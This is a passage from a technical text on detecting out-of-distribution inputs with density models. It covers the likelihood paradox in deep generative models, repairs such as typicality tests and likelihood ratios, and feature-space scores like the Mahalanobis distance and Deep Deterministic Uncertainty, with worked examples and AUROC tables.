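Now let $f$ be the cumulative distribution function $F(x)$, the probability that a random input falls below $x$. Its slope is the original density, so the new density is $p_X(x)/p_X(x)=1$ everywhere. For the standard normal distribution, $x=0$ becomes 0.5 and $x=3$ becomes 0.9987, and both have density 1. A detector using these coordinates could not rank any input as more novel than another. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar transformation exists for many dimensions.

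Other transformations can produce any ranking at all. For a chosen positive score $s(x)$, bounded away from zero, the coordinate

$$z(x)=\int_0^x \frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

has slope $p_X(x)/s(x)$, so the density in the new coordinate is exactly $s(x)$. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh also prove that one can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Requiring the transformed data to follow a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't settle which inputs are novel.

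They also give an example with ordinary colours. In an image of 15,625 random pixels, nearly all are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The near-black pixels occupy a volume of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. One pixel in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, with a density of 0.0001. A detector that uses the exact density flags the dark grey pixels and accepts the white ones, although the white ones stand out to the eye.

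Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input is judged anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to represent it. They draw an analogy with classification, where a perfect classifier should give a picture of a cat the same label in any file format because it still shows a cat. In their view, being anomalous is likewise a property of the thing recorded.

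The analogy is imperfect because a classifier learns from labels, which stay with the examples when the format changes, and unlabelled data contain nothing comparable. Transforming data by their cumulative distribution function makes any density flat, so no rule based on density alone can satisfy the principle and still single out some inputs. The principle therefore doesn't help in choosing between such rules.

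Le Lan and Dinh's objection is also unfair to a user who has good reason to choose particular coordinates. A pharmacologist might record drug concentrations on a logarithmic scale because novel concentrations seem as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. That is knowledge about $q(x)$, and the fact that another scale would rank inputs differently is no reason to discard it. Le Lan and Dinh's own recommendation allows such choices, since they ask users to state this kind of knowledge and justify the representation. Their objection is much stronger against default coordinates such as pixel values, which depend on the camera and later processing and were not chosen to spread novel images evenly.

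Invariance to how the inputs are recorded is a more reasonable requirement when the detector is used to check a predictor. If the inputs are recorded on a new scale and converted back before the predictor runs, the predictor makes the same errors on the same inputs, but the detector may flag different ones. The predictor's errors depend on which inputs it treats as similar, and this is another reason to measure density in the predictor's own features.

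A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the factor $|f'(x)|$ appears in both and cancels. Le Lan and Dinh point out that Bishop interpreted the density threshold as such a ratio in 1994, with a uniform density for novel inputs. To use a ratio, the user has to specify the density for novel inputs explicitly.

### Where high-dimensional data lie

With many features, the region of highest density may contain almost no data. Take 1,000 independent standard normal features. At distance $r$ from the origin, the log density is

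$$\log p(x)=-500\log(2\pi)-\frac{r^2}{2}\approx-919-\frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the origin. However, volume at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{999}$, so there is very little of it near the origin. Most samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6, give or take 0.7, where the product of density and volume is largest. The log density there is about −1,419, 500 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower than at the origin. The density at the origin is thus about $10^{217}$ times higher than where most samples lie, yet only about one sample in ten million falls within a distance of 28 from the origin.

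The typical set consists of inputs whose log density is close to the average:

$$\big|\log p(x)+H\big|\le\epsilon,\qquad H=-E[\log p(X)].$$

$H$ is the entropy of the distribution, here about 1,419 nats, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that familiar inputs should lie in the typical set but need not have the high density that earlier work had presumed.

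A detector that flags only low densities accepts the origin, where all 1,000 features are exactly at their averages. It can also accept an entire foreign distribution. If foreign inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, their average log density is about −1,239, which is 180 nats above the average for familiar inputs. The log density of familiar inputs varies by only about 22 nats, so nearly every foreign input has a higher density than nearly every familiar one, and the AUROC of the exact density is close to zero.

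### How deep generative models ranked unfamiliar images

Deep generative models are neural networks that learn a distribution well enough to produce new samples from it. By the late 2010s, several kinds could estimate densities for images, and researchers again proposed rejecting inputs to a classifier when their estimated density was low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such densities could identify images unlike those in the training set.

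They used three kinds of model. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into Gaussian noise $z=f(x)$. Its log density is exact:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The volume term accounts for how much the network stretches or compresses the space. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as hidden variables and reconstructs it from them.

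The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
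| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A safeguard against low-density images would have rejected many photographs like those in the training set before any house number.

PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same pattern. Glow also gave SVHN a higher density than its own training data when trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) or ImageNet (a large collection of varied photographs). But a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density than SVHN. Images of a single colour received the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model (fewer bits mean higher density).

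Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models gave nearly identical results. A version of Glow with the same volume term for every image still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, so the gap did not depend on that term, which had at first seemed responsible because it was much higher for SVHN.

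They then approximated the log density by a quadratic around the average image. If the training distribution $p^*$ and the foreign distribution $q$ have the same mean $x_0$, the difference in average log density is approximately

$$E_q[\log p(x)]-E_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\frac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,\big(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*}\big)\Big\},$$

where $\nabla^2\log p(x_0)$ describes how sharply the log density curves at the mean, and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices. If the log density curves downwards in every direction, the distribution with smaller variance scores higher. For the 1,000-feature Gaussian, the formula is exact and gives $-\tfrac12(640-1000)=180$ nats, as above.

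For the constant-volume Glow, the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)\ge 0.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian noise, and the $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights. The numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's total pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. Because every term is a square multiplied by positive factors, no choice of weights can make SVHN score lower than CIFAR-10 under this approximation. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Moving the pixel values of any image towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, which is consistent with this conclusion. However, the approximation is crude, and the result applies only to the constant-volume version.

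### Competing explanations

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed a broader cause, the complexity of the images, in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. Photographs of house numbers have large plain areas, while photographs of animals contain fur and foliage. Salehi and colleagues describe an experiment that starts from random noise and repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels. The models assigned higher likelihoods as the images became simpler.

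Another explanation is that the networks learn features shared by many kinds of images. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021), Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows learn generic image features, and Schirrmeister and colleagues found that low-level features dominate the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in nearly all photographs, including those of house numbers. A model that has learned this from CIFAR-10 will predict the smooth areas of an SVHN image easily, even though it has never seen a digit.

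Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves emphasise entropy. If the inputs come from a distribution $Q$, the average log density under a model $P_\theta$ is

$$E_Q[\log p_\theta(x)]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H[Q],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the model fits $Q$, and $H[Q]$ is the entropy of $Q$. Foreign inputs lose likelihood because the model fits them badly, but they can gain more if their entropy is low. In the Gaussian example, the foreign inputs lose 43 nats from the divergence and gain 223 from their lower entropy, a net advantage of 180. The model there is perfect, so better estimation would not help.

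The formula describes averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also derive a bound for individual pairs. If the log density of a random foreign input minus that of a random familiar one has positive mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the foreign input has the higher density with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, this probability is at least 97.8%. They did not measure how much entropy contributes for real images, because entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

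Estimation error is a rival explanation. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs should give house numbers a density of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that actual models' failure to do so suggests poor fit is part of the problem. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) adds that developers cannot fully check the fit. The likelihood of held-out images combines the model's misfit with the unknown entropy of the data, and these images come from the training distribution, so they don't test the model on other kinds of images. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the distributions are fully separate, since even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the distributions overlap.

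Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) report in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave notably lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to MNIST digits. This is difficult to explain by poor fit alone, because the model describes the distribution of its generated images exactly. If we treat those images as the familiar ones, its density still ranks the digits as more familiar.

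Their explanation is that the digits lie in regions of high density but tiny volume, so the model almost never generates them. They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model that places nearly all its probability on a thin sheet and a small share $\delta$ on a thin line far away. Both have width $\sigma$ in the directions they extend and thickness $\varepsilon$ in the others. The centre of the line is denser than the centre of the sheet whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than about $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=0.0001$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, only one sample in 10,000 comes from the line, but its centre is ten times denser than the sheet's.

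The line extends in one direction and the sheet in two. Kamkari and colleagues call the number of directions the local intrinsic dimension. Simpler images vary in fewer independent ways, so they have a lower intrinsic dimension, and a model can give them a high density while assigning them little total probability. This also explains why the effect doesn't occur with images more complex than the training data. If a model gave those images a high density, they would occupy enough volume for the model to generate them, which doesn't happen in practice.

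Most of these explanations are compatible. Low variance, complexity, entropy and intrinsic dimension all describe how small a region the unfamiliar images occupy. They explain how density can be high in that region even though it contains little probability. They do not explain why a model trained only on clothing has a density peak where digits lie. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues also use local pixel statistics.

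### Repairs and where they fail

**Likelihood ratios.** One repair subtracts the log density of a second, more general background model $r(x)$:

$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x)=\log r(x)-\log p(x).$$

A higher score means a more novel input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy term cancels on average, which leaves $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$ for foreign inputs drawn from $Q$. The average score is therefore high only if the background model $R$ fits those inputs much better than $P$ does.

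The background model thus depends on a guess about what novel inputs look like. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on randomly perturbed training images, and Schirrmeister and colleagues used millions of unrelated images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods trained with perturbed inputs as stand-ins for outliers fail on certain outlier datasets.

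**Complexity correction.** Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor, such as the one behind the PNG format, as the background model. If $\ell(x)$ is the log-likelihood and $L(x)$ the size of the compressed image, both in bits per dimension, then

$$S_{\text{complexity}}(x)=-\ell(x)-L(x).$$

The score is high when the trained model needs many bits to encode an image that the general-purpose compressor encodes in few. Suppose a photograph compresses to 6 bits per dimension and a house number to 4. With the likelihoods from the table above, the photograph scores $3.46-6=-2.54$ and the house number $2.39-4=-1.61$, so the house number correctly ranks as more novel. The correction can fail when the foreign images are more complex than the training images, because it then lowers their novelty scores.

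**Typicality tests.** Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score is

$$S_{\text{typical}}=\left|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is an estimate of the entropy. The test detected the foreign datasets in several of the difficult cases. It misses foreign inputs with ordinary likelihoods, though. In the 1,000-feature example, an input whose first feature is 31.6 and whose other features are all zero has a perfectly typical density, but one feature is more than 31 standard deviations from its mean.

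Using several statistics together makes such coincidences less likely. For flows, density-of-states estimation (DoSE) checks whether the log-likelihood, the density of the noise $z$ and the volume term are all ordinary. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes DoSE and the typicality test in a benchmark on recordings of brain activity. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that likelihood-based fixes still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers and ignore the rest of its information.

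**Ensembles.** *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) gives a good argument for using several density models. If we distrust a predictor's outputs far from its training data, we have the same reason to distrust a density model there, since both are neural networks fitted to the same inputs. The WAIC score, which takes its name from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, penalises disagreement between separately trained models:

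$$S_{\text{WAIC}}(x)=-E_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The mean and variance are taken over the ensemble. Using an ensemble helps only if the models assign different densities to unfamiliar inputs. If they all assign higher densities to smooth images, their estimates can be similar and still be wrong.

Kamkari and colleagues compared several fixes on the same pretrained flows. Their own method accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high enough. The table gives AUROC values, with foreign images as the positive cases.

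| Training → foreign images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.073 | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.302 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.996 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

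The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction both perform worse than the plain likelihood in the last two rows, where the plain likelihood already works. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that researchers fitted these methods too closely to the well-known failures and left the easy cases out of their comparisons. A developer who doesn't know whether future inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data can't predict whether such a method will help.

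The last column probably overstates how well the two-threshold method works. For each false-alarm rate, the calculation uses whichever pair of thresholds catches the most foreign images. Someone without foreign examples could not identify that pair. The method can also ignore the dimension, so under this calculation it can never score below the plain likelihood.

### Diffusion models and the current state of detection

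Newer generative models have not made the plain likelihood reliable. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones from pure noise. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests, the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.064 against SVHN, almost the same as the flow. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) also found that image complexity strongly affects these likelihoods, and proposed a corrected ratio. Li and colleagues report that a diffusion transformer can fail badly at OOD detection. In another experiment, they gradually replaced the covariance of a fitted Gaussian model with the identity matrix, and its OOD detection steadily improved even as it described the training data less and less well.

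Many diffusion-based detectors therefore use reconstruction error. They add noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. Familiar images are expected to have smaller errors, but *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows why the opposite can happen. Suppose half the training inputs are at −1 and half at +1, and a foreign input lies at 0. Heavy noise hides which side an input came from, so the model's output is close to 0, the training average. The reconstruction error is then close to 1 for familiar inputs and close to 0 for the foreign one.

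In general, the difference in average squared error between foreign and familiar inputs is the sum of two terms. The first measures how poorly the trained model fits the foreign distribution and is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the two distributions are to denoise, and it can be negative enough that foreign inputs have a lower average error than familiar ones.

Their detector, DUO, combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features to small changes in the input. In the example with inputs at −1 and +1, the model is most sensitive at 0, where a small change determines which side it favours. Sensitivity can therefore reveal a foreign input that reconstruction error misses. The table gives some AUROC values from their comparison on 12 pairs of image datasets. DDPM-OOD is a reconstruction method, and EigenScore measures the diffusion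 model's uncertainty about the clean image.

| Score | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-100 → CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.484 |
| Complexity correction | 0.576 | 0.540 | 0.466 |
| DoSE | 0.693 | 0.752 | 0.520 |
| WAIC ensemble | 0.698 | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.464 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.496 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.427 |
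| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.544 |

Average scores have improved a great deal, but no method works on every pair of datasets. DiffPath, which follows an image's path through the diffusion process, scores 0.887 on CIFAR-100 against CelebA but only 0.328 on SVHN against CelebA. DUO needs no foreign examples, but it selects internal features by testing how well they separate training images from rotated or flipped copies, so it also relies on an assumption about what novel inputs look like.

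Comparisons between papers also need caution, because reported scores for the same method can differ widely. Javid and colleagues report 0.834 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA for LMD, a method that erases part of an image and has a diffusion model fill it in. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists 0.557 for the same method and pair. This difference is larger than most gaps between competing methods.

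Other researchers are trying to make better use of density models. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) shows theoretically that increasing the entropy of unfamiliar inputs improves detection by likelihood. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a continuous flow to turn each image into noise, then test whether the components of that noise look like draws from the expected distribution. They report strict control of false alarms and no bias towards simple images. Such a test would catch the earlier input with one feature at 31.6 and the rest at zero.

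The strongest results without labels now come from changing the representation. *Scaling Pretrained Representations* measures the Mahalanobis distance, the classical single-Gaussian score, in the features of large pretrained image networks. The best network averages 0.990 over nine dataset pairs, compared with 0.868 for LMD, and needs one pass instead of about 10,000.

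## Measuring density in the predictor's own features

A neural network computes its prediction in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. In a classifier, the last layer outputs a probability for each class. The lists from the earlier layers are the network's features. A density model fitted to these features depends on the predictor, unlike one fitted to raw inputs. If two networks learn different tasks from the same photographs, their features differ, so density models fitted to them can flag different photographs as novel.

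Features can also leave out distinctions that make a density fitted to raw inputs a poor measure of novelty. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If it contains as many dogs as cats, each breed of dog is about 100 times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model that captures breed frequencies ranks any dog as far more novel than any cat. A classifier that only has to tell cats from dogs does not need to distinguish breeds, so a density fitted to its features may avoid this problem.

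Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, argue more generally that entropy cannot rise from one layer to the next, because a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. They infer that a density fitted to deeper layers will be less likely to mark an input as new. But the claim about entropy holds only for discrete quantities. A layer that multiplies a continuous feature by ten raises its entropy, so their inference needs an experimental test.

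### From an input to a novelty score

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposes a method that works with any trained classifier. Its basic version has four steps.

1. Run every training input through the classifier and record its features $f(x)$ at a chosen layer, usually the last one before the class probabilities.
2. Compute the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of the features in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for the spread of features around their class means:

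$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}.$$

3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c D_c^2(x),\qquad D_c^2(x)=\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

4. Flag the input if its score is above a threshold, which developers typically set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

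Unlike the earlier detectors, this one uses the training labels, both to train the network and to compute the class means. It still needs no foreign examples and no label for the new input.

The method treats the features of each class as Gaussian, with the same covariance matrix for all classes. If so, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities in the form of a softmax, the function a classifier's last layer computes. Lee and colleagues reason that a softmax classifier's features might therefore be Gaussian. This does not follow, because we could multiply the density of every class by the same function of the features and, after rescaling, the class probabilities would still have the softmax form. That function determines how quickly the density falls away from the training data, which a novelty detector needs to get right, but the softmax form does not determine the function.

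Lee and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption by showing that assigning each input to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the softmax. This tests how well the Gaussians separate the classes, but not whether they describe regions far from every class.

The detector nevertheless worked well on a pair of datasets where image densities had failed. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN house numbers as foreign images. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's highest class probability. A normalising flow's likelihood had scored 0.063 on the same pair.

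Two additions raised the score to 0.991. The first changes each input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class mean, and the second combines scores from several layers. Postels and colleagues point out that the second addition weights the layers with a classifier trained on foreign data. Lee and colleagues report that training data alone are enough to choose the settings, but 0.939 is the safer estimate for a developer with no foreign examples.

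### The relative and nearest-neighbour scores

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied the idea of a likelihood ratio to features. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, regardless of class, and subtract the squared distance $D_0^2$ to its centre:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c D_c^2(x)-D_0^2(x).$$

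This reduces the influence of features that vary as much within a class as they do across the whole training set.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the Gaussian assumption, having found that the features in their network's classes failed a statistical test for it. They divide each feature vector by its length, store the results for the training set, and score a new input by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

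$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad z=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

To see how the three scores differ, suppose a classifier has two features and two equally common classes, with means at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$. Within each class, both features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. An input with features $(3,3)$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 from the nearer mean. About 95% of familiar inputs score below 5.99, so the detector flags this one.

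For the relative score, the Gaussian for the whole training set is centred at $(0,0)$. The gap between the classes raises the variance of the first feature to 10, while the variance of the second stays at 1. The squared distance from $(3,3)$ to this centre is $9/10+9=9.9$, so the relative score is $9-9.9=-0.9$.

For the nearest-neighbour score, suppose the stored training features are $(3,0)$, $(4,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and their negatives. Dividing $(3,3)$ by its length gives $(0.71,0.71)$. Its nearest neighbour is $(4,1)$, which scales to $(0.97,0.24)$, so the distance with $k=1$ is 0.53.

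| Features of the new input | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$, a class mean | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| $(3,3)$ | 9 | −0.9 | 0.53 |
| $(3,10)$ | 100 | −0.9 | 0.99 |
| $(0.1,0)$, almost midway between the classes | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 |

The relative score doesn't depend on the second feature. That is useful if the feature is irrelevant, but it also means that the input at $(3,10)$, ten standard deviations from the mean, scores the same as one at the class mean. The nearest-neighbour score misses $(0.1,0)$ because that input points in the same direction as $(3,0)$, and dividing by length removes the only difference between them. Two inputs are much less likely to point in exactly the same direction when there are hundreds of features.

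### Which score works best on real networks

Ren and colleagues examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, using CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. Familiar and foreign images differed mainly in the 120 directions in which the features varied most. Distances in the remaining directions were similar for both and obscured the difference. The relative score, which addresses this problem, raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

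On a genomics benchmark, they found that the plain Mahalanobis score got worse as the classifier improved. From an early to a late stage of training, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative score did not have this problem and finished at 0.690. A developer who selects a network for its accuracy may therefore get a worse detector.

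Sun and colleagues compared the plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores on the same network, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of foreign images that each detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower values are better.

| Foreign images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.7 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
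| LSUN (scenes) | 45.2 | 67.7 | 18.5 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 54.6 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Textures | 66.5 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 62.5 | 83.5 | 47.8 |
| Average | 57.7 | 37.9 | 29.2 |

The nearest-neighbour score has the better average, but the Mahalanobis score is better on three of the five datasets. The Mahalanobis score accepts 6% of the scenes in one dataset and 84% in another, so its results are hard to predict. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian assumption, because only the nearest-neighbour method divides each feature vector by its length.

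That step also matters for the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The detector built on the more accurate network (87.1%) accepted 58.2% of foreign images, while the detector built on the other (84.5%) accepted only 31.3%. In the first network, feature vectors varied in length far more than they would under the fitted Gaussians. Inputs with short feature vectors got low novelty scores whether they were familiar or foreign.

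Single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, so the detector can accept them. Generative models had also given these images very high densities. Müller and Hein divided the features by their length before computing the distance, and found consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet networks. In the two-feature example, the same step made the detector miss an input midway between the classes, but its benefits clearly outweighed the loss for these networks.

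### Feature collapse

A network trained to separate its classes can discard information that doesn't help separate them. If it maps an unfamiliar input to features typical of the training data, the density there is high and the detector accepts the input. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Collapse is hard to avoid without giving up the benefit of using features. In the earlier example, a predictor used only the first of two input features, and a density of raw inputs flagged $(0,6)$ whether or not the second feature mattered. A density fitted to the predictor's own feature accepts $(0,6)$ in both cases. This avoids a false alarm when the second feature is irrelevant, but fails to flag a wrong prediction when that feature matters.

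Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) to about 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The classifier had no label for dogs, so it misclassified all of them. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

The reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and rebuild them, can reveal lost information. But it can miss inputs that the network reconstructs well even though their codes are far from all the training codes. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) therefore adds the Mahalanobis distance of an input's code from the training codes to the reconstruction error. With each handwritten digit in turn as the familiar class, the combined score had a higher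 AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combined score because it uses code sizes that suit reconstruction error. For the digit 5, the combined score had a lower AUROC at the size used (0.802 against 0.920), but it reached 0.944 at a larger size.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, try to prevent collapse while the network is training. They want distances between features to stay roughly in line with distances between inputs:

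$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert\;\le\;K_U\,d(x_1,x_2).$$

Because $K_L$ is above zero, the lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

They encourage both properties by combining residual connections with spectral normalisation. A layer with a residual connection adds its input $x$ to its result $g(x)$. Spectral normalisation limits how much $g$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c<1$, the whole layer multiplies them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c=0.5$, ten such layers multiply distances by a factor between 0.001 and 58, so the guarantee against collapse weakens quickly with depth.

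The lower bound cannot hold for every pair of inputs to a complete image network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while a typical ResNet has 512 final features, and any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 512 must give some different inputs the same features. The bound could still hold approximately for realistic images, which occupy a small part of pixel space.

The constraint also works against one reason for using features, which is that they can discard information the task doesn't need. If the lower bound holds, a change to the background must change the features even when it has no bearing on the label. Preventing collapse therefore means keeping some of this information, and a density model can again treat an irrelevant difference as novelty.

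After training, the method estimates two kinds of uncertainty separately. For estimation uncertainty, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, this time with a separate covariance matrix for each, and computes the density of the mixture:

$$q(z)=\sum_y q(y)\,q(z\mid y),\qquad z=f(x).$$

For noise, it uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

$$H(x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x).$$

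An image that could equally be a 4 or a 9 has probabilities of 0.5 each and an entropy of 0.69. A clear 4 with a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against trusting the prediction at all if the feature density is low. If the density is high, the entropy indicates how ambiguous the input is.

Softmax entropy and feature density are kept separate because neither can replace the other. Softmax entropy is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs because one network can give such an input high entropy while another trained on the same data gives it low entropy. Feature density doesn't distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones, since both were common in training.

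The table gives AUROC values with foreign images as the positive cases. The ensemble combines five separately trained networks, so each prediction takes five times as much computation.

| Training → foreign images | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 → Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
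| CIFAR-100 → Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

The method thus matches an ensemble with much less computation. It does much worse on a harder pair, ImageNet and ImageNet-O, with an AUROC of 0.594 for a ResNet and 0.632 for a wider version. VGG-16, an older type of network without residual connections or spectral normalisation, reached only 0.517. This suggests that the constraint helps, but the networks differ in other ways, and Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections may explain some of the good performance.

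Their experiments in active learning give better evidence that the density measures estimation uncertainty. In active learning, an algorithm repeatedly chooses which inputs a person should label next. Labels for inputs with high estimation uncertainty should improve the predictor most. The classifier reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels when the algorithm chose handwritten digits by low feature density, compared with 245 when it chose them by softmax entropy.

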